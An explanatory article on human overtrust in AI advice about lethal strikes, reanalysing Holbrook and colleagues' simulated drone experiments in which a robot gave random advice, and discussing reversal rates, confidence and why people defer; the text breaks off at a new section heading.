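# Overtrust in AI advice about whether to kill

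## What does it mean to trust a machine too much when deciding whether to kill?

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting or following a machine more than its performance warrants. Researchers first studied it in people who worked with autopilots and factory automation. It has become a military question because armed forces now use software that picks out possible targets and leaves a person to decide whether to strike. That person is a safeguard only to the extent that they can tell the software's good advice from its bad advice. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this with experiments in which people sort enemies from civilians, or hostile aircraft from friendly ones. Participants give an answer, see how a machine or a human adviser classified the same target, and then answer again.

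### One trial

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants supervise a simulated drone that flew itself to twelve destinations. At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed past in about five seconds. Four were marked with a checkmark for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had as long as they liked to recall which one it had carried.

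Participants answer "enemy" or "ally" and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot, which the experimenters have introduced as a partner making its own assessment, then gives its answer. Participants do not know that the robot cannot process the images. It agrees with them on half the trials and disagrees on the other half, regardless of the correct answer. They answer and rate their confidence again, and the robot repeats its agreement or disagreement. They then choose between withdrawing and firing a missile, which sets off an animation of the site exploding, and get no feedback on whether they were right.

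The experimenters also told participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing would not protect the innocent. They showed participants pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. The robot introduced itself as fallible and said that the final decision was the participant's.

Threat identification means judging whether a target is an enemy or a civilian, or whether an aircraft is hostile or friendly. Holbrook and colleagues wanted participants in their version to be unsure of what they had seen and to take the stakes seriously. They did not intend it to resemble how armed forces identify targets.

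### What the robot stands in for

The nearest military equivalent of the robot is a decision support system, which is software that gives a human decision-maker information or recommendations without acting itself. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), military versions can identify friendly and enemy forces, detect patterns in sensor data, propose courses of action, plan routes, allocate supplies and help decide which casualties to treat first. The US military's Maven Smart System, for instance, uses computer vision to help identify targets and passes the information to commanders, who make the decision.

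A human expert can accept or reject what such a system proposes, but an expert who overtrusts it may approve nearly everything, so the review filters out very little. The expert may not be at fault, though. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the error belongs to whoever wrote the procedures.

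### Trust is not the same as reliance

Researchers in this field usually follow *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. This definition fits targeting a little awkwardly, since the person who trusts the machine is seldom the person killed by a mistake. Trust differs from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, shortage of time and a person's confidence in their own skill can all intervene.

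People can follow a machine they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their teaching assistants more than AI systems but took their questions to the AI, which was available at any hour and spared them from looking foolish. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a household robot made unusual requests. Participants who saw it malfunction rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but were about as likely to do what it asked as those who had not. Compliance did depend on the kind of request, for example whether its effects could be undone.

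Obedience is weak evidence of trust. The experiment most often cited for overtrust in robots is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, in which all 26 participants followed a robot through a mock fire, although half of them had watched it guide people badly minutes before. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) object in *More Than Trust* that the experimenters asked participants afterwards whether using the robot showed that they trusted it, which may have suggested the answer. They instead showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked why they would comply. In the fire scenario, 93% would have followed one robot and 79% the other. Some of the reasons were about looks, such as one robot's broad shoulders, which reminded people of a policeman. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information, gives another reason for caution.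 It cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task, both of which are present in targeting, changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a machine can do. Lee and See describe it as poor calibration, meaning a poor match between a person's trust and the machine's abilities. (Researchers also use "calibration" for the match between a person's confidence in an answer and how often such answers are right.) In one of Lee and See's examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust can also fall short of what a machine can do, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

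Definitions of overtrust differ. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues (2021), in *Overtrusting robots*, quote one that says a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance that it will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. Including the loss seems important for lethal decisions, because an operator could judge a system's error rate correctly and still overtrust it by underestimating the harm each error would do. Researchers use the word for behaviour as well as attitude. Holbrook and colleagues infer overtrust mainly from how often participants deferred to random advice, though they also asked participants to rate the robot's intelligence, to check whether those who deferred thought it competent.

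### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a formal definition from earlier work on automation, which adds that people use the machine's output as a shortcut in place of looking and thinking for themselves. This leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice from a machine, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

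A medical experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), tested software that checked prescriptions. The software reduced errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did without the software. They also acted on false alerts.

In targeting, the term "error of commission" can mislead, because it refers to following the machine's wrong advice, not to firing. Someone who correctly identifies an enemy but then accepts the machine's mistaken classification of "civilian" and withdraws has committed an error of commission without using violence. An error of omission might be a strike that goes ahead because the software failed to flag a family in the building and nobody checked. The drone simulation cannot measure errors of omission because the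 robot always gives an answer, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their aircraft-identification experiment. Any error rates these studies report therefore exclude omissions.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that should be followed. For example, a participant might mistake a civilian site for an enemy one and fire even after the machine correctly labels it civilian. In each relevant trial, Kahn and colleagues count following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion. This rule is workable, but it means inferring a disposition from a single act. They concede that someone who sticks to a first answer may feel sure of it and have no view of algorithms. Similarly, following one piece of bad advice doesn't establish automation bias, because the person may have weighed it sensibly.

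### What a reversal rate can and cannot show

The sequence of answer, advice and final answer comes from research on how people take advice from one another. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes the original form, the judge-advisor system of 1995. One person estimates a quantity, sees another person's independent estimate and then gives a final figure. If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 200 and the final figure is 130, the person gave the advice a weight of 30%. Someone choosing between enemy and civilian can't move partway toward the advice, so the measure is only whether they changed their answer, which is called a reversal.

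When a person and a machine give the same verdict, researchers need the person's first answer to tell influence from coincidence. For the same reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) does not count trials in which the first answer already matches the advice as evidence for or against reliance. The method has become standard, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed. But the method sacrifices some realism, because an operator whose screen opens with a recommendation may never form an independent first answer.

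The reversal rate is the share of trials in which a person changes their first answer, and it depends heavily on which trials are counted. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the number of switches to the machine's answer by the number of trials that began in disagreement, and Holbrook and colleagues' main figures likewise cover the trials in which the robot disagreed. Kahn and colleagues' summary tables count every trial in which a participant received advice, including those in which the advice matched the first answer. If a machine disagrees half the time and people switch to its answer in 60% of those cases, the first method gives a rate of 60% and the second gives 30%.

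Even with the right denominator, the rate does not show whether people were wrong to change their minds. When there are only two possible answers and person and machine disagree, exactly one of them is right, which leaves four outcomes:

| First answer | Machine's advice | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Resists bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
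| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Benefits from good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Under-reliance |

A reversal rate adds the second and third rows together, so sixty reversals in a hundred disagreements could mean that people corrected sixty mistakes or abandoned sixty correct answers.

People can override an AI often and still accept too much of its bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a non-military study, participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of all trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Since the AI was right in three trials out of four, they discarded about 28% of its good advice and accepted about 61% of its bad advice. Changing the interface made people more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. Between two versions, the share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%,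 while the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

Von Felten and colleagues use two measures to separate these. Relative self-reliance is the fraction of the time that people held firm when they were right and the machine was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the fraction of the time that they switched when they were wrong and the machine was right. A perfect judge of advice scores 1 on both, while someone who always defers to the machine scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

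### Risk and ambiguity

Telling good advice from bad is harder when nobody knows how often the adviser is right. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where a person knows the odds, from ambiguity, where information needed to work out the odds is missing. The standard illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A bet on red is a risk, with a one-in-three chance of winning. A bet on black is ambiguous, because the chance of winning could be anything from zero to two in three. *Recent developments in modeling preferences* (Camerer and Weber, 1992) reviews the evidence that people prefer to bet on events they know more about, even when they think the chances are the same.

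Holbrook and colleagues designed their simulation to be ambiguous. Participants had no accuracy figures for the robot or themselves, and no feedback from which to work them out. People who lack information tend to look for more, and the only further information available in this task was the robot's opinion.

Real targeting is usually closer to the case of the black balls, whose odds are unknown, than to that of the red ones. The person deciding on a strike often cannot find out who is in a building before the decision is due, and may not find out afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues note that the record can also be skewed, as when officials assume that the people killed in a strike were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. A system scored against that record would look more accurate than it was. Testing beforehand can supply some of the missing odds, but an operator facing an unfamiliar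 place or a new enemy tactic has to guess how far a success rate measured in a trial still applies.

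## How often did people change their answer in the simulated drone strikes?

Holbrook and colleagues ran their drone simulation twice, first with 135 university students in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed with them, the students changed their identification of the target 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3% of the time. First answers were usually right and the robot's advice was random, so most of these changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

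### The participants and the robot

The students, 78.5% of them women, had an average age of 21 and took part for course credit. The researchers had planned to test 100 but had time to test 145 because software for another study was delayed. They dropped ten sessions in which equipment failed. About half the students sat two metres from RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid robot with a moving torso and arms and an animated face. The rest saw the same robot projected on a screen.

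For the second experiment, the researchers recruited adults through the online platform Prolific and paid them $4.50 each. The participants' average age was 42, and 42.8% were women. The researchers kept only people who said they had taken the task seriously. Each participant interacted with one of three animated robots, which ranged from a humanoid to a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box.

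Both groups went through the same 12 trials. Each trial showed eight photographs for 650 milliseconds each, with no gaps between them. The one that participants had to identify was always between third and sixth in the sequence, presumably because people remember the beginning and end of a series best. The researchers had tested the task beforehand to make it hard enough that participants had a reason to listen to the robot, but not so hard that they had no reason to resist it. Before hearing from the robot, students were right on 72.1% of trials and online participants on 65.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Average confidence in both groups was about 55 out of 100.

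The robot gave participants mixed signals about its competence. It said that it could be wrong, but also that it was programmed to process images of this kind, and in the laboratory it turned towards the photographs as if watching them. It added that its software was separate from the software that displayed the pictures, so participants had no reason to suspect that it already knew the answers. In a practice trial, the robot agreed with whatever the participant chose. This was no evidence of skill, but the robot would have seemed right to anyone who felt sure of their own answer.

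The robot's answers, though described as random, depended on the participant's. Over the 12 trials, the robot agreed six times and disagreed six times in a fixed order, while the pictures appeared in random order. If it was due to disagree and the participant had said "enemy", it said "ally". A robot that works this way will be right about half the time overall, however accurate the participant is. But when it disagrees, it is right only if the participant was wrong, which for the students was the case in about 28% of disagreements.

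### How often they gave way

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Strike decisions that went against the first identification, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
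| Final identifications that were right, after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

(The 41.3% is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with other results from the same experiment.)

The robot disagreed with each student six times, or about 810 times in total, and the students changed their answer in about 470 of those trials. In the same number of trials where the robot agreed, they changed about ten answers. Over all 12 trials, the students reversed about 30% of their answers and the online group reversed about 35%.

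These averages do not show how much individuals differed. A rate of 67.3% could mean that everyone changed their answer in about four of every six disagreements, or that two-thirds of people always changed it and the other third never did. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reported that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the figure is a share of disagreements, not of people. The share of people who changed their answer at least once cannot be lower than the average reversal rate, and it is probably a good deal higher.

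It is unclear why the online participants changed their answers more often. They got fewer first answers right, perhaps because they saw the pictures on their own screens, which varied in size. People who find a task harder have more reason to take advice, but this group was about as confident as the students. The online group was also older and more varied than the students. The researchers changed the people, the setting and the equipment at once, so the difference between 58.3% and 67.3% can't be attributed to any one of them.

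Participants decided whether to fire only after the robot spoke a second time. Holbrook and colleagues counted a strike decision as reversed when it went against the participant's first identification, for example when someone fired on a target they had first called civilian. The reversal rates of 61.9% and 66.7% are close to those for identifications, as one would expect if most people acted on the answer they had just given. They therefore do not independently confirm the result for identifications.

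In the laboratory, students reversed their strike decisions slightly more often than their identifications, by 3.6 percentage points. So in at least that share of disagreements, a student kept an identification but reversed the strike decision. Some of these students may have yielded to the robot's second objection. Others may have still believed that the target was an enemy but not wanted to fire. Online, strike decisions were reversed slightly less often than identifications, by under one point, so the second prompt doesn't seem to have added much to the first.

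Social pressure from a talking robot can explain only a small part of the reversals. The robot thanked participants who changed their minds and told those who didn't that it still disagreed, which could have trained them to go along with it. But the online machine with the text box did neither during the trials, and participants still reversed 65.1% of their identifications when it disagreed.

### Abandoning "enemy" and abandoning "civilian"

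In both experiments, participants were more willing to change their answer from "enemy" to "civilian" than from "civilian" to "enemy". A reversal rate counts both changes equally, though the first would probably lead a participant to call off a strike and the second would probably lead them to fire on people they first took to be harmless.

Holbrook and colleagues report this difference as regression coefficients. If these are log-odds, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "civilian" in both experiments. The odds of reversing a strike decision were 2.1 times as high after "enemy" among the students and 2.3 times as high online.

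The article does not give the matching percentages, but it is possible to estimate them by assuming that half of all first answers were "enemy":

| Estimated share reversed after the robot disagreed | First answer "enemy" | First answer "civilian" |
|---|---|---|
| Students, identification | 64% | 52% |
| Students, strike decision | 71% | 53% |
| Online, identification | 72% | 62% |
| Online, strike decision | 76% | 57% |

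These estimates are rough, partly because the regressions also include trials in which the robot agreed. They suggest that participants were more careful about killing than about sparing. Even so, when participants first answered "civilian" and the robot said "enemy", they fired more than half the time.

Holbrook and colleagues take the difference as a sign that participants took the simulation seriously and were reluctant to kill, even in pretence. They suggest that in real decisions, bad advice to harm might sway people less than bad advice to refrain from harm. The symbols might also explain the difference in identifications, since the article describes no version in which the researchers swapped the enemy's checkmark and the ally's tilde. If a tilde is easier to recognise in a fast sequence, that alone would have made people more likely to stick with "civilian". But this explains less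 well why the gap widened when participants went from identifying the target to deciding whether to fire on it, so reluctance to kill probably accounts for at least part of the gap.

### What the reversals did to accuracy

Holbrook and colleagues do not say how many reversals corrected a mistake and how many abandoned a right answer, but their other figures are enough to work it out. Let *p* be the share of first answers that were right. Let *c* be the share of those right answers that participants reversed after a disagreement, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they reversed. People end up with the right answer either by keeping a right one or by changing a wrong one, so:

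final accuracy = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

The overall reversal rate is the sum of the two kinds of reversal:

reversal rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *w* and leaves 2*pc* − *p*. Rearranging gives:

*c* = (reversal rate − final accuracy + *p*) / 2*p*

For the students this is (0.583 − 0.538 + 0.721) / 1.442, or about 53%. Putting that value back into either equation gives a *w* of about 72%. The calculation assumes that first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as overall, which is reasonable because the pictures came up at random.

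The students' first answer was right in about 584 of their 810 disagreements with the AI and wrong in about 226. They abandoned about 310 of the right answers and corrected about 162 of the wrong ones. That left them with 436 right answers, which is the 53.8% that the researchers report.

The students did not follow the robot blindly. They seem to have had some sense of when they were right, and those who kept their answers had initially been more confident. If the students had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy after a disagreement would have fallen to about 46%. In the researchers' regression, the odds of a reversal were about 2.3 times as high when the first answer was wrong, close to the ratio of about 2.2 implied by the reversal rates of 53% for right answers and 72% for wrong ones.

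The students reversed wrong first answers at about 1.35 times the rate of right ones, which wasn't enough to keep their accuracy from falling. Right first answers outnumbered wrong ones by 2.6 to 1, so the students would have had to reverse wrong answers at 2.6 times the rate of right ones to break even.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports both rates directly for a non-military experiment. Participants who had no previous experience with AI and received its advice with a written explanation switched in 73.3% of cases when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and in 76.7% of cases when they had been wrong and the AI was right. The explanations were convincing but gave these participants almost no help in telling good advice from bad. The students in the drone simulation, who got no explanation, did better, with a gap of about 19 percentage points between the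 two rates. However, the tasks were different, so this is only a loose comparison.

### Accuracy over the whole task

The students' accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points, from 72.1% to 53.8%, but only in the half of trials in which the robot disagreed with them. In the other half, they kept nearly all of their first answers, so their accuracy stayed at about 72%. Their accuracy across the whole task was therefore about 63%, a loss of about nine points.

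UC Merced said in its press release that first choices were right about 70% of the time and that final choices fell to about 50% after the robot's advice, but it didn't mention that the second figure leaves out half of the trials. A reader would conclude that participants' final choices were no better than chance. The article explains the exclusion in its results section, but its discussion section mentions only a drop of about 20% caused by random advice.

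Both ways of counting are valid, but they measure different things. The figure for disagreements shows how much damage the robot did when it contradicted someone. The figure for the whole task also depends on how often it contradicted them, which the experimenters chose. If a robot disagreed in only one trial out of ten and people responded in the same way, they would lose less than two points overall. However, people might give more weight to an objection that comes rarely.

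### A figure that does not add up

In the second experiment, first answers were right 65.0% of the time, the reversal rate was 67.3% and final accuracy was 41.3%. The same equations then give 70% for *c* and 62% for *w*, so the online participants would have reversed right answers more often than wrong ones. This contradicts the regression Holbrook and colleagues report for this experiment, in which the odds of a reversal were about 2.1 times as high for wrong answers, so the reported results can't all be right.

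When the robot disagreed with participants, it was wrong about 65% of the time, so anyone who followed it often enough would do worse than chance. Low accuracy is therefore not suspicious in itself. But participants who reversed two-thirds of their answers at random would have scored about 45%. To score 41.3%, they would have had to be worse than random at choosing which answers to change.

The reversal rate itself looks sound, because the rates for the three robots, weighted by the number of participants, average 67.3%. For the figures to fit the regression, first answers would have had to be right in more than 75% of the disagreement trials and in less than 55% of the others. It is almost impossible that the pictures in the disagreement trials happened to be that much easier, because the pictures were in random order and there were roughly 2,500 trials of each kind.

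The final accuracy of 41.3% is therefore the figure most likely to be wrong. A figure of about 51% or 52% would fit the regression, the reversal rate and the accuracy of first answers. Participants would then have reversed about 62% of their right answers and 77% of their wrong ones, much like the students. Participants' accuracy after a disagreement would have fallen by about 14 points instead of 23.7, and their overall accuracy would have been about 58% instead of 53%.

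This is an inference from summary figures, and it doesn't explain how the error arose. A single mistyped digit would not explain it, because the article also gives the fall as 23.7%, which matches 41.3%. The journal does not appear to have published a correction. Holbrook and colleagues have posted their data on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, so a recount could settle the question. Accuracy in the second experiment fell on either reading, but the size of the fall is uncertain, so the reversal rate is safer to cite.

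### Missing comparisons

Neither experiment included a group that answered twice without hearing advice in between. Some people will change their answer to a hard question just because someone asks it again, which may suggest that their first answer was wrong. The reversal rates of 1.2% and 2.2% after the AI agreed do not measure how often this happens, because agreement gives people a reason to keep their answer.

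A robot study that did have such a group, *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018), gives some idea of the size of the problem. Participants answered questions alongside several robots. Those who saw the robots' answers changed their own to match 29% of the time, while those who did not made the same change 6% of the time. The baseline in the drone task could well be higher than 6%, since the researchers designed the task to leave people unsure. Even if it were 18%, the robot would still be responsible for most of the reversals.

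Some of the same researchers included this kind of comparison in another project. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality simulation of a shooting on a university campus. A robot guides participants around a building and makes two obvious navigation errors. When the shooting starts, it tries to lead them past nearby exits towards a distant one close to the gunman. For one group, the robot instead announces that it will power down, so that the researchers can see what people do without its advice. A version of the drone task in which the robot stayed silent would have allowed the same comparison.

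The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people would have deferred less to a person who gave the same random answers as the robot. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority, although they voiced the same moral tensions as participants with a human adviser. Such doubts may matter less when the task is to say which symbol was on a photograph. If people would have followed a human just as readily in the drone task, part of what Holbrook and colleagues call overtrust in AI is a readiness to defer to any adviser who seems competent.

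None of the participants were recruited as soldiers or drone operators. Holbrook and colleagues call for studies with military, police and emergency personnel, and for more realistic tasks. In the simulated strikes, participants could learn nothing more about who was inside the buildings by looking at them longer. An analyst examining real footage can look for vehicles, weapons or children, and can sometimes ask for another pass or check a second source.

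The simulation also set no time limit on answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it was not particularly stressful. They suspect that people might trust a machine more in combat or an emergency, because such situations strengthen the desire to act effectively and to bond with teammates, but their experiments did not test this.

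## What happens to people's confidence, and why do they defer?

Participants in the drone simulation grew more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement didn't depend on whether they were right. When it disagreed, those who kept their original judgment grew less confident, and those who changed it ended up little or no more confident than they were at the start. They probably deferred mainly because they thought the robot was good at the task. But the researchers asked about that belief only after the task, when deferring could already have shaped it.

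### Confidence before and after the robot's answer

Holbrook and colleagues report average first ratings of 55.3 out of 100 among the students and 56.3 online. The second rating depended on whether the robot had agreed and on what the participant then did. The students' results were as follows:

| | First confidence | Final confidence | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot agreed, student kept the answer | 55 | 71 | 72% |
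| Robot disagreed, student kept the answer | 66 | 56 | 81% |
| Robot disagreed, student changed the answer | 49 | 48 | 34% |

(The last column is an estimate from the published accuracy and reversal figures. The first row assumes that students began the agreement trials with average confidence.)

The online group showed much the same pattern. Confidence rose from about 56 to 72 when the AI agreed with people, and fell from 67 to 59 when it disagreed and they kept their decision. When they changed their decision, confidence rose slightly, from 50 to 54, which did not happen among the students.

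Confidence gave participants some protection against bad advice. Those who held firm had started about 17 points more confident than those who gave way, and students who held firm were right about four times in five. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, cites similar evidence that people with more self-confidence are less likely to follow an AI's incorrect advice.

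But the students' final confidence ratings were a poor guide to who was right. Students who had resisted the robot were right more often than students it had agreed with, yet they were about 15 points less confident. A commander who relied on these ratings would have given more weight to the less accurate group.

Some of the fall in confidence among people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed may have had nothing to do with the robot. People who keep an answer tend to be those who felt unusually sure of it, and a lower rating is likely to follow an unusually high one even if nothing happens in between. The rise after agreement is harder to explain this way, because nearly everyone kept their answer when the robot agreed, so keeping it didn't single out people with low first ratings. Without a group that heard nothing from the robot, there is no way to tell exactly how much of either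 change the robot caused.

### Why the rise after agreement matters

When two observers independently reach the same answer, each has reason to be more confident. How much more depends on how good the other one is. If *p* is the chance that a person's first answer is right, *r* is the chance that the machine's is, and their errors are unrelated, then:

chance of being right after agreement = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

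The robot in the simulation was right half the time, so its agreement should not have changed anyone's confidence. If someone is 60% likely to be right, agreement from such a machine leaves the chance at 60%, whereas agreement from a machine that is right 70% of the time raises it to 78%.

In over a quarter of the trials in which the robot agreed with a student, the student's answer was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues do not report separately how much confidence rose in those trials. But in their regressions across all trials, confidence shifted about a tenth of a standard deviation more favourably after wrong first answers than after right ones. Wrong answers started with lower confidence and so had more room to rise, which may entirely explain the difference. Still, there is no sign that students gained more confidence when their first answers were right.

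A reversal rate doesn't measure this effect, because the participant's answer stays the same. The effect did little harm in the simulation, since participants had nothing further to check. But an operator who feels sure because a machine agreed may not ask for another pass over a building.

People may be more confident when an adviser agrees with them, whatever they think of the adviser. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (2025), an experiment with deepfake advisers, participants' confidence averaged 70 when their decision matched the advice and 55.6 when it did not. Whether the adviser seemed trustworthy made no difference to their confidence (averages of 62.6 and 62.9). But trustworthiness is different from skill, and in the drone experiments, participants who thought the robot more intelligent gained more confidence when it agreed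 with them.

### Competence or conformity?

People may defer to a machine because they believe it knows better, which social psychologists call informational influence, or because they want to fit in or avoid the friction of contradicting it, which is called normative influence. Accurate information about a machine's error rate should help someone who overestimates its ability but may do little for someone who dislikes disagreeing with it.

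The students who gave way to the robot had low confidence, and on average they felt no surer after taking its answer. This could be a sign of conformity, but we would expect much the same if they believed the robot was competent. Suppose someone is 60% sure of an answer and thinks the robot is right 70% of the time. If it disagrees, they should switch, but they should be only 61% sure of the new answer, because their own judgement still counts against it. Someone who starts out 80% sure should keep their answer but become only 63% sure of it.

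So a person who weighed the advice sensibly but overestimated the robot would gain a lot of confidence when it agreed with them, lose some when they held firm against it, and gain almost none when they gave way. Participants' confidence roughly followed this pattern, although their ratings were not probabilities and the fall among those who held firm was smaller than in this example. Giving way can also add little confidence when the advice is good. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants who switched from a wrong answer to an AI's right one were no more confident than participants who made errors.

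The more direct evidence for belief in competence comes from the questionnaires that participants filled in after the simulation. They rated the robot's intelligence on five-point scales with opposites such as "incompetent" and "competent" at either end. The average was about 4 for every version of the robot, including the machine that answered by text box. Participants who gave higher ratings reversed more often when it disagreed. For each standard deviation in rated intelligence, the odds of reversing an identification were about 1.7 times as high among the students and 1.9 times as high online, if the coefficients are log-odds. (Holbrook and colleagues print these coefficients with a minus sign, presumably because the model was set up to predict keeping an answer.)

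Participants in the online experiment also rated how well they and the robot could do this task. They gave the robot 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". But their own first answers were right more often than the robot's. The higher participants rated the robot relative to themselves, the more likely they were to reverse their identifications and their strike decisions. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds because they trusted the robot's competence, "rather than (or in addition to)" a motive to conform.

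The confidence ratings also contain a hint of conformity. Online participants who gave way to the text-box machine gained 6.8 points of confidence, while those who gave way to the talking humanoid gained only 2.6. Those who held firm lost 7.1 points against the text-box machine and 10.6 against the humanoid. Perhaps some people went along with the humanoid to avoid an awkward exchange but remained unconvinced. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they had expected the humanoid to affect confidence more whether people gave way or held firm. Conformity of this kind could account for only a small part of the deference, because people often reversed their decisions for the text-box machine too.

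### Why people might expect a machine to be good at this

The robot gave participants no real evidence of skill, so they may have assumed from the start that it was competent. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched another participant and a robot choose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and fast. Viewers still rated the robot as more confident in its choices (54.2 out of 100, against 45.7 for the person) and more competent.

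This difference reappeared when the robot was replaced with a plain "computer algorithm". It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people, and it disappeared overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face. People therefore seem to expect machines to be good at some tasks and not others, and recalling a symbol on an aerial photograph is close to the tasks they expect machines to do well. The drone robot never stated how confident it was, but these results suggest that participants may have assumed its confidence was high.

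### The trouble with asking afterwards

Participants rated the robot's intelligence only after all twelve trials, so the direction of cause is unclear. They may have deferred because they thought it was intelligent. But someone who had just given way to it five times might also decide it was intelligent to avoid admitting that they had abandoned good answers for no reason. Participants' ratings of their own skill have the same problem, since a person who has repeatedly given up their own answer is likely to conclude that they were bad at the task.

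A third possibility is that something else affected both people's beliefs about the robot and how often they deferred to it. Participants who found the photographs especially hard to follow might have deferred more often, rated themselves poorly and assumed that a machine did better. This would produce the correlation even if beliefs about the robot had no effect on deference.

There is good evidence that receiving advice from an AI raises people's confidence in it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. They randomly chose 146 of them to receive a plan written by ChatGPT for the second and third events, while the other 154 worked alone throughout. Everyone rated their confidence in themselves and in AI systems before and after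 each event. After allowing for first ratings, those who received the advice had more confidence in the AI's information than those who did not, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Prior attitudes cannot explain the difference, because the advice was assigned at random.

Some of that added confidence was reasonable, because people with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for those without. But the researchers had secretly cut three important steps from each AI plan, and people who saw the advice were less likely to include those steps than people who did not (17.9% against 24.7%). The boost did not carry over to the fourth event, which everyone planned alone.

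Colombatto and colleagues also report that advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but this finding is less certain. The two groups did not differ on average, and the claim depends on a weaker link between first and later ratings among people who received advice. In an earlier study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and those who declined it gained more confidence in themselves. The researchers warn that attitudes reported at the end of that study may be passing impressions left by the task, a caution that also applies to the drone experiments.

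Disagreement can affect ratings too. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* (2026) reports four experiments using imagined scenarios in physical education, in which conflict with an AI's advice was associated with lower trust in the AI and less belief in one's own ability. The drone robot disagreed with everyone equally often, so the number of disagreements cannot explain why some participants rated it higher than others. But participants had quite different experiences of the robot before they answered the questionnaire. Those who gave way ended most trials in agreement with it, while those who held firm openly disagreed with it for half of the simulation.

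To settle the matter, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about a machine before the task and then count how often they deferred. Colombatto and Fleming did the first part by showing 57 people two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, with feedback on every choice. They then made both algorithms 65% accurate and removed the feedback. Participants still judged the previously better algorithm to be more confident, at 58.9 against 55.1. This shows that beliefs about a machine's accuracy can change how confident people think it is, though the effect was small and the experiment did not measure whether anyone followed the algorithms' advice. Together with the ratings from the drone task, this result makes belief in the machine's competence the more likely main explanation for deference, but does not prove it.

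### When the machine says how sure it is

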